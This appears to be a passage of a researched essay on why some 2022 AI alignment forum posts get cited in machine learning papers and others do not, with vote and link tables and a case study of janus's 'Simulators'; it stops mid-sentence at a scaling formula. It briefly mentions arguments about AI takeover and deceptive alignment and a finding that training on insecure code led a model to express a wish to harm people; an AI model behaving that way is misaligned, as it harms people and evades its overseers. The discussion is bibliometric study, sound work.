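# Why some AI alignment forum posts are cited in machine learning papers and others are not

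## Votes, forum links and citations

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked discussion websites that hold much of the early writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Posts there appear without academic peer review. Machine learning papers now cite a few of these posts as standard references but hardly ever cite many others, including some with far more votes. A post can receive karma (its vote score), pingbacks (links from other posts) and citations (entries for the post itself in the reference lists of research papers). These counts come from different people doing different things, so a post can have a lot of one and very little of another.

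### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. According to LessWrong, the site has so much writing about AI because his work also attracted people who cared about the subject. Anyone can open an account and write on almost any topic, but moderators review every new post and may reject those by newcomers.

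The AI Alignment Forum is much narrower than LessWrong, whose team launched it in 2018 and runs it on the same code and database. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by 2021, but only 50 to 100 members could post without review or promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Anyone else who submits a post waits up to three days for a decision, and the post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page still gave the same range in August 2026, but it also still listed the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, so the number may not have been updated. In the discussion of *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to send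 out invitations in rounds.

Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong. It has two scores, one from Alignment Forum members and a larger one that combines the votes of both sites.

The founders meant this arrangement to do some of the work of a journal, with votes in effect replacing referees. They argued that journals and conferences may once have been the best way to organise discussion, but that a forum with immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality" now offered a young field more. Votes can replace referees only to the extent that voters reward what other researchers will later need from a post, and a poll from the forum's open beta gives some reason to doubt that they do. The team asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see various kinds of content. New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4, new machine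 learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods, background assumptions and research agendas 4.1. The sample is tiny and the gaps are small, but these users wanted informal discussion nearly as much as new research, and somebody writing up an experiment rarely has a reason to cite an informal discussion of agendas.

### Karma and pingbacks

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A reader can upvote a post because it is correct, or because it is brave, funny or well written.

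The score depends on the strength of each vote and the voter's karma, as well as the number of voters. On the scale that jimrandomh and co-authors described for the site, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth 1 to 16 points, depending on the voter's karma. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma is worth 10 points, the same as ten ordinary votes from newcomers.

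A post's visibility also affects its karma. The front page sorts posts by karma and recency, so a post that does well early stays visible longer and gets more votes. Moderators also choose about three posts a week for an email list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Karma also drifts from year to year as the readership grows and the rules change. For example, an ordinary vote could be worth 3 points until February 2020. Comparing posts from a single year avoids most of this drift, but not the other problems.

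LessWrong introduced pingbacks in autumn 2019. When one post links to another, the site lists the linking post at the foot of the linked one, and LessWrong described the feature as equivalent to "cited by". The lists were incomplete at first because the software did not recognise some of the site's older address formats. A pingback takes more effort than a vote because somebody has to write a post that builds on the earlier one, argues with it or at least points to it.

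Some forum links are routine. More than two dozen of the pingbacks under LessWrong's FAQ come from the site's monthly welcome threads, which direct newcomers to it. The pingbacks include comments as well as posts, and one comment is from the separate Effective Altruism Forum.

In December 2023 a member of the LessWrong team queried the site's database for posts from 2022 and published the result as a spreadsheet, with the post *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*. The compiler had wanted such a list for the site's annual review, as a way to find good posts that voters had overlooked. These are some of its rows:

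| Post (2022) | Karma | Pingbacks | Pingbacks from other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | 870 | 159 | 157 |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 862 | 28 | 28 |
| What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like | 647 | 17 | 17 |
| Simulators | 612 | 128 | 123 |
| A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn | 273 | 97 | 90 |
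| How likely is deceptive alignment? | 101 | 48 | 35 |
| Notes on Resolve | 9 | 28 | 0 |

"AGI Ruin" is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, and "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" is a reply by Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher. The reply received eight fewer karma points than the original and 28 pingbacks, compared with the original's 159. In his post on the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares claims that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not. His post has less than a third as much karma as Christiano's reply but more than three times as many pingbacks.

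One plausible explanation is that readers could vote for Christiano's reply as a statement of a whole position, while later authors who wanted to discuss one particular claim had to link to Soares. The spreadsheet cannot confirm this because it records only the links, not people's reasons for making them.

The two counts are related, though. Among the hundred or so most linked posts of 2022, the five with the most karma include the two with the most pingbacks, "AGI Ruin" and "Simulators". The other three have fewer than 30 pingbacks each. Because the sheet ranks posts by pingbacks, its first hundred rows leave out popular posts that hardly anyone linked to, so the two counts probably diverge more than these rows show.

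Self-links also distort pingback counts. David Gross's "Notes on Resolve" has as many pingbacks as Christiano's reply, but all of them come from Gross's own posts. The third chapter of Steven Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AI has 37, of which 28 come from his own posts. One commenter guessed that his posts would probably all drop off the list if the compiler excluded self-links. The compiler added a column for links from other authors, but defended using the summed karma of the linking posts, even with self-links included. The compiler argued that if a follow-up does well, that is some evidence for the post it grew out of. By this measure Soares's post leads Christiano's by 7,728 to 1,860, a wider gap than in the pingback count.

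Two smaller cautions apply to the sheet. A reader asked whether its totals include comments or only posts, which is a fair question given the contents of the list under the FAQ. Also, a post from January 2022 had nearly two years to gather links, about a year more than a post from December 2022.

### How a citation gets counted, or doesn't

Citations come from a different group of people than votes do. Researchers cite a post because it gives their paper a method, a result to compare against, a definition, or a motivation for its question. Some citations are only a courtesy, but even then the researcher has to know the post and think reviewers will accept it as a source. The readers who gave Christiano's reply its 862 karma did not have to consider whether reviewers would accept it.

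Forum posts are easy to cite. An entry needs only a name, a title, a year and a web address, and reference managers such as Zotero can file it as a blog post. However, these entries are difficult to count.

Web of Science and Scopus, two large citation databases, concentrate on journals and conference proceedings. Google Scholar usually shows higher citation numbers than either because it also counts citations in books and some non-scientific journals, according to Utrecht University Library's guide *Google Scholar (EN)*. It is therefore the natural place to look up a forum post, although Google did not design it for that.

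Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* requires a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles. LessWrong does not meet this requirement, and the Alignment Forum meets it only on a generous reading. Each page should also carry machine-readable tags for title, author and publication date. If any of these is missing, the software ignores the other tags and works from the page's layout, which Google concedes will sometimes produce errors. Google Scholar lists some forum posts and misses others. Searching for everything from one site does not reliably show which posts are missing, since Google warns that the total it returns is an estimate from a small fraction of the index.

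To avoid all this, an author can put the text in a PDF with the title in large type, the authors' names beneath it and a section headed "References" at the end, then link to it from a personal page. Google says its robots should normally find such a file within several weeks. So part of the obstacle is a post's format rather than its content.

Even when a post is listed, the same text sits at separate addresses on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to both. Google Scholar tries to handle this by grouping versions of a work, as its *Publisher Support* page explains. The web page *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* adds that Google Scholar treats very similar text at different addresses as one work.

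Names and titles cause more difficulty. Soares posted "sharp left turn" on the forum as "So8res", so one paper may credit Soares and the next So8res. Google warns that references may fail to match a listing with the wrong author or title. "Simulators" is by "janus", who gives no surname. People tend to call Soares's post by the last three words of its twelve-word title. The title of Lee Sharkey's post on sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding out what a neural network represents internally) is preceded by the label "Interim research report", which a citing author could easily drop. Each variant could scatter one post's citations over several entries, or leave them matching none.

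The software also reads references only from a section with a standard heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", and it expects formal entries there. A link to a post in a footnote or in the running text therefore adds nothing to the post's citation count. The library of Southern Connecticut State University warns students that a work may have citations even if it has no "Cited by" link, and that the counts can include duplicates. Counts can therefore be too high or too low, but most of the errors described here lower the counts for forum posts.

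Posts also lose citations to papers about the same work. Researchers often use a post to announce a paper, or turn a post into a paper later, and other researchers then cite the paper. The post "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" has 100 karma and 20 pingbacks in the spreadsheet, and it announces a paper of the same title. Anyone who uses that work will cite the paper, so the post's own citation count can stay near zero even if the work is widely used. If Google Scholar instead merges the two as versions of one work, the post appears to have all of the paper's citations.

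Counting a post's citations reliably is slow because it requires opening the citing papers, checking that each entry refers to the post itself, and recording the date and the index. When only an index count is available, a difference of a few citations between two posts means very little.

Some surveys of the field would miss forum posts even if citation counts were perfect, because they exclude the forums. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research on the safety of AI systems and found a wide range of work on concrete present-day problems. Their search of Web of Science and Scopus up to November 1, 2023 returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by snowball sampling from 11 influential papers and kept 383 after screening. They deliberately left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, reasoning that peer review ensures a standard of quality. In discussing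 the paper's limitations, they acknowledged the omission, called the forums "central platforms for discussing AI safety topics within certain communities", and said a truly comprehensive analysis would cover them.

The omission matters because the review disputes the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, but its sample excludes two of the places where people write most about that risk. Several of the 383 papers could also contain an idea from the same forum post, and the review would not show it.

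## The posts compared

LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022, according to *voting results for the 2022 review*, the post that closed the site's annual vote on the year's best writing. The comparison covers seventeen of these posts, called the 2022 set. Nine have very high karma, five are technical posts with fewer votes, and three are conceptual posts that other forum authors often link to. Conceptual posts make arguments or define concepts and report no experiments of their own.

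The posts compared are all from 2022, so each has had roughly the same time to collect citations. Comparing a post from 2018 with one from 2022 would mostly measure the difference in age. The oldest post is from 5 April and the newest from 22 December, so they were between 25 and 33 months old in January 2025, the date of the survey used below.

The comparison is limited to posts from 2022 because a public spreadsheet gives their karma and pingbacks, and because anyone writing a survey in 2024 had time to notice them. This excludes some obvious examples, such as the August 2020 "logit lens" post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which interpretability researchers cite. It describes a way to read a language model's provisional guesses partway through its computation.

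### Choosing the seventeen

Nine posts came in by a rule. They have the most karma in the spreadsheet that accompanies *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*. Two of them are Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply. The others are:

- "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", by lc, on ways to hold back the companies building advanced AI
- "Simulators", in which janus describes language models as simulators of the characters and texts they produce
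- "Let's think about slowing down AI", Katja Grace's case for taking a deliberate slowdown seriously
- "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why", a guide to who was working on what
- "chinchilla's wild implications", by nostalgebraist, on what a DeepMind result about training data meant for future language models
- "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", by Ajeya Cotra
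- "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking", Neel Nanda's study of how a small network learns a kind of arithmetic (grokking is a sudden jump from memorising examples to solving new ones)

The other eight are judgement calls. Five are technical posts with fewer votes, included because only one of the nine contains experiments. "Mysteries of mode collapse", by janus, describes how some trained models keep giving the same few answers. "Causal Scrubbing" presents a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, for testing a proposed explanation of what part of a network does. "The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable" breaks a language model's weights into directions that people can interpret. The remaining two are Lee Sharkey's post on sparse autoencoders and Tomek Korbak's "RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian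 inference", which reinterprets a common way of fine-tuning language models.

The three conceptual additions have 43 to 97 pingbacks each. One is Soares's "sharp left turn" post. In another, "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argues that a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. The third, "The shard theory of human values", describes human values as a collection of drives that people learn in particular situations.

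Neither the rule nor the judgement is very good. The 99 posts in the spreadsheet's top rows leave out popular posts with few links. GreaterWrong's ranking of 2022 posts by karma, with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) at the top, does not exclude these. In a December 2025 copy of this ranking, the nine posts are at places 1 to 5, 11, 12, 19 and 21.

Most of the twelve posts in between would be useless for this purpose. They include a short story, an essay on fatherhood and two long posts about sleep and lithium, which machine learning researchers had no reason to cite. But "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" (395 karma) and Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (370), which are also in the ranking, would have been sensible choices for the set.

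The nine would also differ slightly if chosen at another date. "Reward is not the optimization target" had 341 karma in the spreadsheet and 375 two years later, which puts it ahead of the grokking post (373) and Cotra's (365). It is in the set anyway, as one of the judgement picks.

Choosing posts by judgement has a worse problem, because anyone picking technical posts from 2022 in hindsight already knows which ideas caught on and is likely to think first of the posts behind them. The picks are therefore weak evidence of how often technical posts in general get cited. A partial remedy is to run the same citation check on all 99 posts in the spreadsheet's top rows, which nobody picked by judgement.

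The pingback counts also have a small flaw. Fourteen posts in the set have exactly one pingback fewer in the post's own table of a hundred posts than in the spreadsheet. The most likely reason is that the post links to everything in its table, so it became a pingback to each entry before the compiler ran the query again. For thirteen of the fourteen, the summed karma of the linking posts is also exactly 24 points higher in the spreadsheet, which fits one new linking post with 24 karma. The extra link is a noticeable share of the 17 pingbacks to lc's post, but it makes no difference to "AGI Ruin".

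### Looking for citations

A large survey is a reasonable place to look for standard references, since its authors try to cover a field and anyone can check its reference list. Ideally, the citation column below would draw on a fixed panel of at least three surveys, one on interpretability and two on alignment in general, but it uses only the interpretability survey.

That survey is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. The authors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, and smaller research groups. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one review on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences.

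Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left the forums out of their review, but Sharkey and colleagues' reference list includes at least 35 different posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, as well as one comment. A post's absence from that list therefore cannot be due to a rule against forum posts.

A post might also be absent from the survey for other reasons, most obviously its subject. A survey of interpretability has no particular reason to cite Grace's post on slowing down AI or Cotra's on AI takeover. Only four of the seventeen posts are about interpretability: the grokking post, "Causal Scrubbing", the post on singular value decompositions and the one on sparse autoencoders. The survey is therefore a fair test for those four but a weak one for the rest.

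A second problem is that the survey shares authors with some of the posts. Lee Sharkey is the first author of both the survey and the sparse autoencoder post. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill worked on both causal scrubbing and the survey. Researchers know their own work best and cite it most readily, so the survey's citations of these posts are weaker evidence of wide use than citations by other researchers would be.

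The other thirteen posts would be more likely to appear in broad alignment surveys, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has more than 730 references, or *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). The table does not include data from either, so "not found" means only that the interpretability survey does not cite the post, and other papers may still cite it.

The 2026 report shows how a paper can be cited in place of a forum post. It cites "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" as a 2024 conference paper, while the spreadsheet lists a 2022 forum post of the same title, with 97 karma and 8 pingbacks. The report also cites web pages, including a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute and a post on Anthropic's alignment site, so the reason is not simply that it required peer review.

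The interpretability survey also cites papers in place of earlier forum posts. The 2022 post "Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction" has 172 karma, but Sharkey and colleagues cite the later paper on the same work. On grokking, they describe how a small network learned to add numbers by a method that researchers "only understood in retrospect", and credit a 2023 conference paper by Nanda and four co-authors. The forum post on that work came out in August 2022, several months before the conference, but is not in the survey's reference list.

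Even a well-kept reference list may not give an exact count of the posts cited. The causal scrubbing project has three entries in the survey's list, one for the main post and two for companion posts with results. The entries are dated October 2022, December 2022 and 2023, and the first lists three authors while the others list nine. Another forum post, on reading sparse autoencoder features with the logit lens, appears twice because one entry includes Joseph Bloom's middle name and the other does not.

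The second measure of citations would be a total from an index such as Google Scholar, with the date of the lookup. No post in the set has a dated total, so the table omits that column. An undated total would be worse than none because citation counts keep growing.

Citations would be an imperfect measure even with a full panel. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 6,442 conference papers to study how far AI safety and AI ethics research have grown apart. They mapped who writes papers with whom, partly because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive an idea. That concern is stronger for a single reference list than for thousands of papers.

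### Marking the traits

Each post gets a yes or no for five traits. Several of these judgments are close, and another person applying the same definitions might change a few.

A post is relevant to language models if it studies them or applies its method to them. This excludes "AGI Ruin", which concerns advanced AI of any design. It also excludes the grokking post, whose network does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and isn't trained on ordinary text. A looser definition would include the grokking post, because its network is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

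A post counts as having released code if its authors put runnable code online with it. Nanda's grokking post and the post on singular value decompositions each came with a notebook. "Causal Scrubbing" and the sparse autoencoder post get a question mark because it is uncertain whether they met this criterion.

A post counts as having quantitative experiments only if it or a companion to it reports measurements from experiments that its authors ran. nostalgebraist calculated the numbers in "chinchilla's wild implications" from DeepMind's published results, and "Mysteries of mode collapse" relies mainly on text samples from the models. Both are marked "no", though the second could be marked "yes".

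A coined name is a new label for a method, phenomenon or idea. "Causal scrubbing", "simulators", "shard theory" and "sharp left turn" clearly qualify. Cotra's post gets a yes for "human feedback on diverse tasks", her label for the training method she analyses, although few people would look up the post under that name. "Mode collapse" and "grokking" were already terms in machine learning. "Reward is not the optimization target" is a memorable title, but it is a claim rather than a name.

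Academic ties were the hardest to mark. A post gets a yes if at least one author had a university position, doctoral study, conference papers or academic co-authors at the time of the post, taken here as 2017 to 2022. Yudkowsky gets a no because his workshop paper with an Oxford researcher dates from 2015. Soares gets a yes for a 2020 philosophy article written with a university philosopher, though it has little to do with machine learning. Authors who write under pseudonyms with no visible affiliation (janus, lc and nostalgebraist) get a no because a reader of the post cannot see any ties they may have.

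### The table

The karma and pingback counts come from the December 2023 spreadsheet. The citation column shows whether each post has its own entry in the reference list of the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues. The rows run from most to least karma.

| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Citation found | Language models | Code | Experiments | Coined name | Academic ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
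| AGI Ruin | 870 | 159 | not found | no | no | no | no | no |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 862 | 28 | not found | no | no | no | no | yes |
| What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like | 647 | 17 | not found | no | no | no | no | no |
| Simulators | 612 | 128 | not found | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Let's think about slowing down AI | 522 | 18 | not found | no | no | no | no | yes |
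| What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why | 411 | 24 | not found | no | no | no | no | yes |
| chinchilla's wild implications | 403 | 19 | not found | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Without specific countermeasures | 367 | 84 | not found | no | no | no | yes | no |
| A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking | 367 | 49 | later paper only | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reward is not the optimization target | 341 | 63 | not found | no | no | no | no | yes |
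| Mysteries of mode collapse | 279 | 33 | not found | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The sharp left turn post | 273 | 97 | not found | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| The shard theory of human values | 238 | 43 | not found | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Causal Scrubbing | 195 | 36 | yes, with two companion posts | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes |
| The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices | 192 | 12 | not found | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
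| Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders | 126 | 17 | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | yes |
| RL with KL penalties | 114 | 13 | not found | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Of the seventeen posts, only "Causal Scrubbing" and the sparse autoencoder post have their own entries in the survey's list. They rank 14th and 16th by karma.

Pingback counts do not distinguish the cited posts from the others either. "Causal Scrubbing" has 36 pingbacks, but seven posts without an entry have more. The sparse autoencoder post has 17, the same as lc's post on containment.

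The three posts with the most votes have only one yes between them across the five traits, for Christiano's academic ties. The bottom four have thirteen yeses and two question marks out of twenty.

Both cited posts are about language models, report experiments and have authors with academic ties. The post on singular value decompositions shares these three traits and also has code, but it has no entry and the fewest pingbacks in the set. Korbak's post is about language models and has an academic author, but it reports no experiments and also has no entry.

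The sharpest difference in the table is between posts that report experiments and posts that don't. Of the four that do, two have entries and a third is represented by its later paper. None of the thirteen posts without experiments has an entry. However, the four posts with experiments are also the only four about interpretability, the survey's subject, so the table can't show whether the experiments or the topic explain the difference.

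The other traits give weaker patterns:

- Seven posts deal with language models, and both cited posts are among them.
- Eleven posts have an author with academic ties, again including both cited posts, but this trait is so common in the set that it says little.
- One of the five posts with a coined name has an entry, compared with one of the twelve without.
- Neither of the two posts marked yes for code has an entry, and the two with a question mark are the two cited posts. The column would look quite different if both question marks became yeses.

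Of the 99 posts in the spreadsheet's top rows, only "Causal Scrubbing" and the sparse autoencoder post are in the survey's list, the same two as before. Choosing eight posts by judgement therefore did not miss any other cited posts among the most linked ones of 2022, but it did make cited posts look more common than they are (two in 17, compared with two in 99).

Sharkey and colleagues did cite other forum posts from 2022, but these ranked lower on the site. "Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research" had 88 karma and 9 pingbacks in December 2023, and "But is it really in Rome?", a test of a technique for editing facts in a language model, had 102 karma and 8 pingbacks. They also cited Christiano's December 2022 post "Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?", but not his 862-karma reply to Yudkowsky.

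## Relevance to language models

Nearly every post on the Alignment Forum is about AI in some way, so relevance to language models needs a narrow definition. A post is relevant only if it makes a claim about how language models behave or how people train them, and a paper on language models could use or test that claim.

One way to check whether a language model paper could use a post is to try writing the sentence that would cite it. For example, a paper could cite janus's "Mysteries of mode collapse" for the claim that fine-tuned language models tend to give the same few answers. The claim that advanced AI may escape human control might appear in an introduction, but removing it would change the paper little.

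Conceptual posts are the best test of the trait because nobody cites them for code or experiments. Four of these posts deal with language models: "Simulators", "chinchilla's wild implications", "Mysteries of mode collapse" and Korbak's post on fine-tuning. "Simulators" is the most useful of the four for this test. It contains no measurements and is missing from the interpretability survey, but papers from 2026 still cite it.

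### The argument of "Simulators"

janus published the post on 2 September 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company (hence still no academic ties in the table). Writers on alignment had spent the previous decade comparing imagined designs for advanced AI, such as an agent that pursues a goal or an oracle that only answers questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, a plain summary of the post, explains that janus thought GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, was none of these.

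Developers train GPT, a neural network, to estimate the probability of each possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. janus treats the text so far as the state of a small world and the network as the rule that determines its next state, much as the laws of physics determine a planet's orbit.

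Text generated by a language model may contain a character with goals, such as a villain planning a robbery. The network that generates the text does not share his goals, and would just as readily generate his arrest. janus calls the network the simulator and the things that appear in the text simulacra. A simulacrum can be an agent, a group of agents, or something inanimate, such as weather or a rock.

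janus then states a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. In systems trained by reward, people had usually assumed that the trained network and the agent were the same thing. janus thinks this assumption fails for GPT. janus also points out that a model does not write its own prompts during training, so training gives it no direct incentive to control them.

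Few of the post's ideas were wholly new. janus quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. janus later described the post as mostly obvious and uncontroversial. Some readers disagreed, including a LessWrong reviewer who thought the main claim was wrong because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a person can easily multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor a number.

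Another reviewer complained that "it was simulating someone who would say that" explains very little about why a model gave a particular answer. Much of the disagreement depends on what "simulate" means. Generating text step by step is a simulation in a fairly weak sense. The claim that the network internally models the people and events behind the text is much stronger, and the post's argument does not depend on it. Both claims are about language models, so a paper on language models has a reason to discuss them.

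### The papers that took it up

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the idea to describe chatbots without attributing human minds to them. In their simpler description, a chatbot plays a single character. In the other, for which they cite janus, it maintains a "superposition", a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

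The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This would not happen if the chatbot had settled on one object at the start.

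Shanahan and colleagues apply the same check to false statements. If a model is making something up, repeated sampling should give answers that differ widely in meaning. If its training data contained an outdated fact, the answers should hardly vary. A model playing a dishonest character may also answer consistently, but its dishonesty should become apparent when different users ask the same question in different contexts. The paper reports no experiment on these expectations, but other researchers could test them. It also cites a second LessWrong post, by Cleo Nardo, on how to predict the output of GPT-4.

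However, the paper is weak evidence that strangers would cite "Simulators", because two of its three authors had already worked on a closely related idea. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described language models as "multiverse generators", in which each possible next token opens another branch of the story. janus's blog has an essay called "Language models are multiverse generators". *Link to language models are multiverse generators*, a LessWrong post recommending the essay, says the essay also introduced Loom, a tool for exploring such branches. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, written for a printed collection of janus's posts, credits janus with the multiverse idea, the simulator idea and Loom. The overlap does not show how Reynolds and McDonell were connected to janus, but it is too close to treat the paper as independent.

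The later citations are better evidence. *Heads or Tails* (2025) sets out a formal account of simulation and cites janus's post, where its author first came across the idea of language models as simulators. Academic versions of the idea existed by then, so the paper did not have to cite a forum post.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, claims no originality and names janus among six earlier sources. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

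Researchers can use this version of the idea about simulated characters to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the response in a training example, and they expect training on that example to make the Assistant more like that character. For instance, earlier experiments had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the response is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader effect goes away.

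*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) starts from the "simulator picture", citing janus alongside two academic papers, and then measures where it needs changing. G. prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to play 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and had each character write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then had to judge, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written a given summary.

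As the Assistant, the model gave "me" an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The other characters' judgments were less symmetrical. As the pirate, the model gave the dragon's summaries 0.97, but as the dragon, it gave the pirate's only 0.30.

For the more unusual characters, the best predictor of these judgments was how surprising the text was to the character compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant. G. tried other characters in the Assistant's place, and none worked as consistently. The result is correlational and comes from one model, and the Assistant was a poor reference for characters that already resembled it. Even so, it changes the simulator picture, because "Simulators" gives no character a special position.

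*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites janus for the hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to simulate the people who wrote its training text. The reasoning is that a writer's traits and values stay fairly constant, so inferring who is writing makes the next words easier to predict.

Neither Marks, Lindsey and Olah nor G. has a visible link to janus comparable to that of Reynolds and McDonell. But G. also wrote a companion paper with Lindsey, so the two citations may not be independent.

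Other papers use the idea from "Simulators" but credit someone else. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes a language model as a simulator containing countless simulacra, and credits the framing to Shanahan and colleagues. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), which argues philosophically that such characters might have minds, also cites Shanahan and colleagues for the characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning a model on stories about people can give the Assistant those people's traits, attributes the persona selection model to Marks and colleagues. A citation count for "Simulators" would therefore understate how far its idea has spread.

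Discussing janus is also different from using the post. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes janus's attempts to draw Anthropic's Claude into talk about the end of the world and quotes one observer who dismisses them as a bid for attention, but this passage does not address whether language models are simulators.

janus's other post in the set is "Mysteries of mode collapse", but when G. mentions that fine-tuned models give less varied output, the citations go to two papers from 2024. One paper's choice of references proves little, but it fits the difference between the posts. "Mysteries of mode collapse" reports something that other people could later measure more carefully, and a researcher will usually cite the better measurement. "Simulators" offers a way of describing models, and later measurements do not replace that so easily.

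### Posts about AI in general

The most popular posts in the set make a different kind of claim. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that people must align the first dangerously capable AI on the first attempt, and that methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail on it. He also argues that training a system to do well on an objective does not reliably make it want that objective.

Researchers cannot test the first two claims on an ordinary language model because the claims concern systems much more capable than those available in 2022. The third is closer to machine learning, but "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) treats the problem at length, so researchers can cite that paper instead. A paper would be most likely to cite "AGI Ruin" for a sentence like "some researchers expect advanced AI to cause human extinction". Papers that include such a sentence usually have only one,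 and they could cite many other texts for it.

lc's containment post is about what people who expect alignment to fail should do about the companies building advanced AI. Its claims concern strategy and activism, and it is hard to think of a sentence in a machine learning paper that would need it. A study of the movement against AI development might.

Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" argues that people concerned about AI risk had dismissed a slowdown too quickly, and that societies have held back other technologies that looked valuable. A policy paper could cite it to show that some writers have proposed deliberately slowing AI development. A LessWrong reviewer guessed that the post had been very influential, because slowing AI down became a much more common goal around the time it appeared. If the reviewer is right, the post changed what some people worked towards, and citations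 in machine learning papers would not show that.

A small pilot study gives some evidence of how machine learning researchers react to writing of this kind. Its organisers randomly selected authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's main conferences. About 28 of them went through the same eight introductions to AI safety in a fixed order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

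Participants liked Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" best overall, followed by a talk by Vael Gates on what AI researchers think about the future of AI, and then an essay by Sam Bowman urging language researchers to take safety seriously. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" came second to last, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Several disliked philosophical or speculative approaches and an emphasis on existential risk.

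This fits the idea that posts like "AGI Ruin" do poorly with these readers, but it is only indirect evidence. None of the eight texts is in the 2022 set, and liking a text is different from citing it. The popular texts were also more technical, were mostly by machine learning researchers and, as one commenter pointed out, put less emphasis on extinction, so the study cannot isolate the effect of subject. Stuart Russell's short piece on AI in general even did better than Cotra's piece on deep learning. The texts also came in a fixed order, so the first may have influenced how people read the rest.

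### Two hard cases

"chinchilla's wild implications" clearly meets the definition. It is about language models and full of numbers, so by the reasoning above it ought to be easy to cite. It starts from a formula that DeepMind researchers had fitted to their experiments:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

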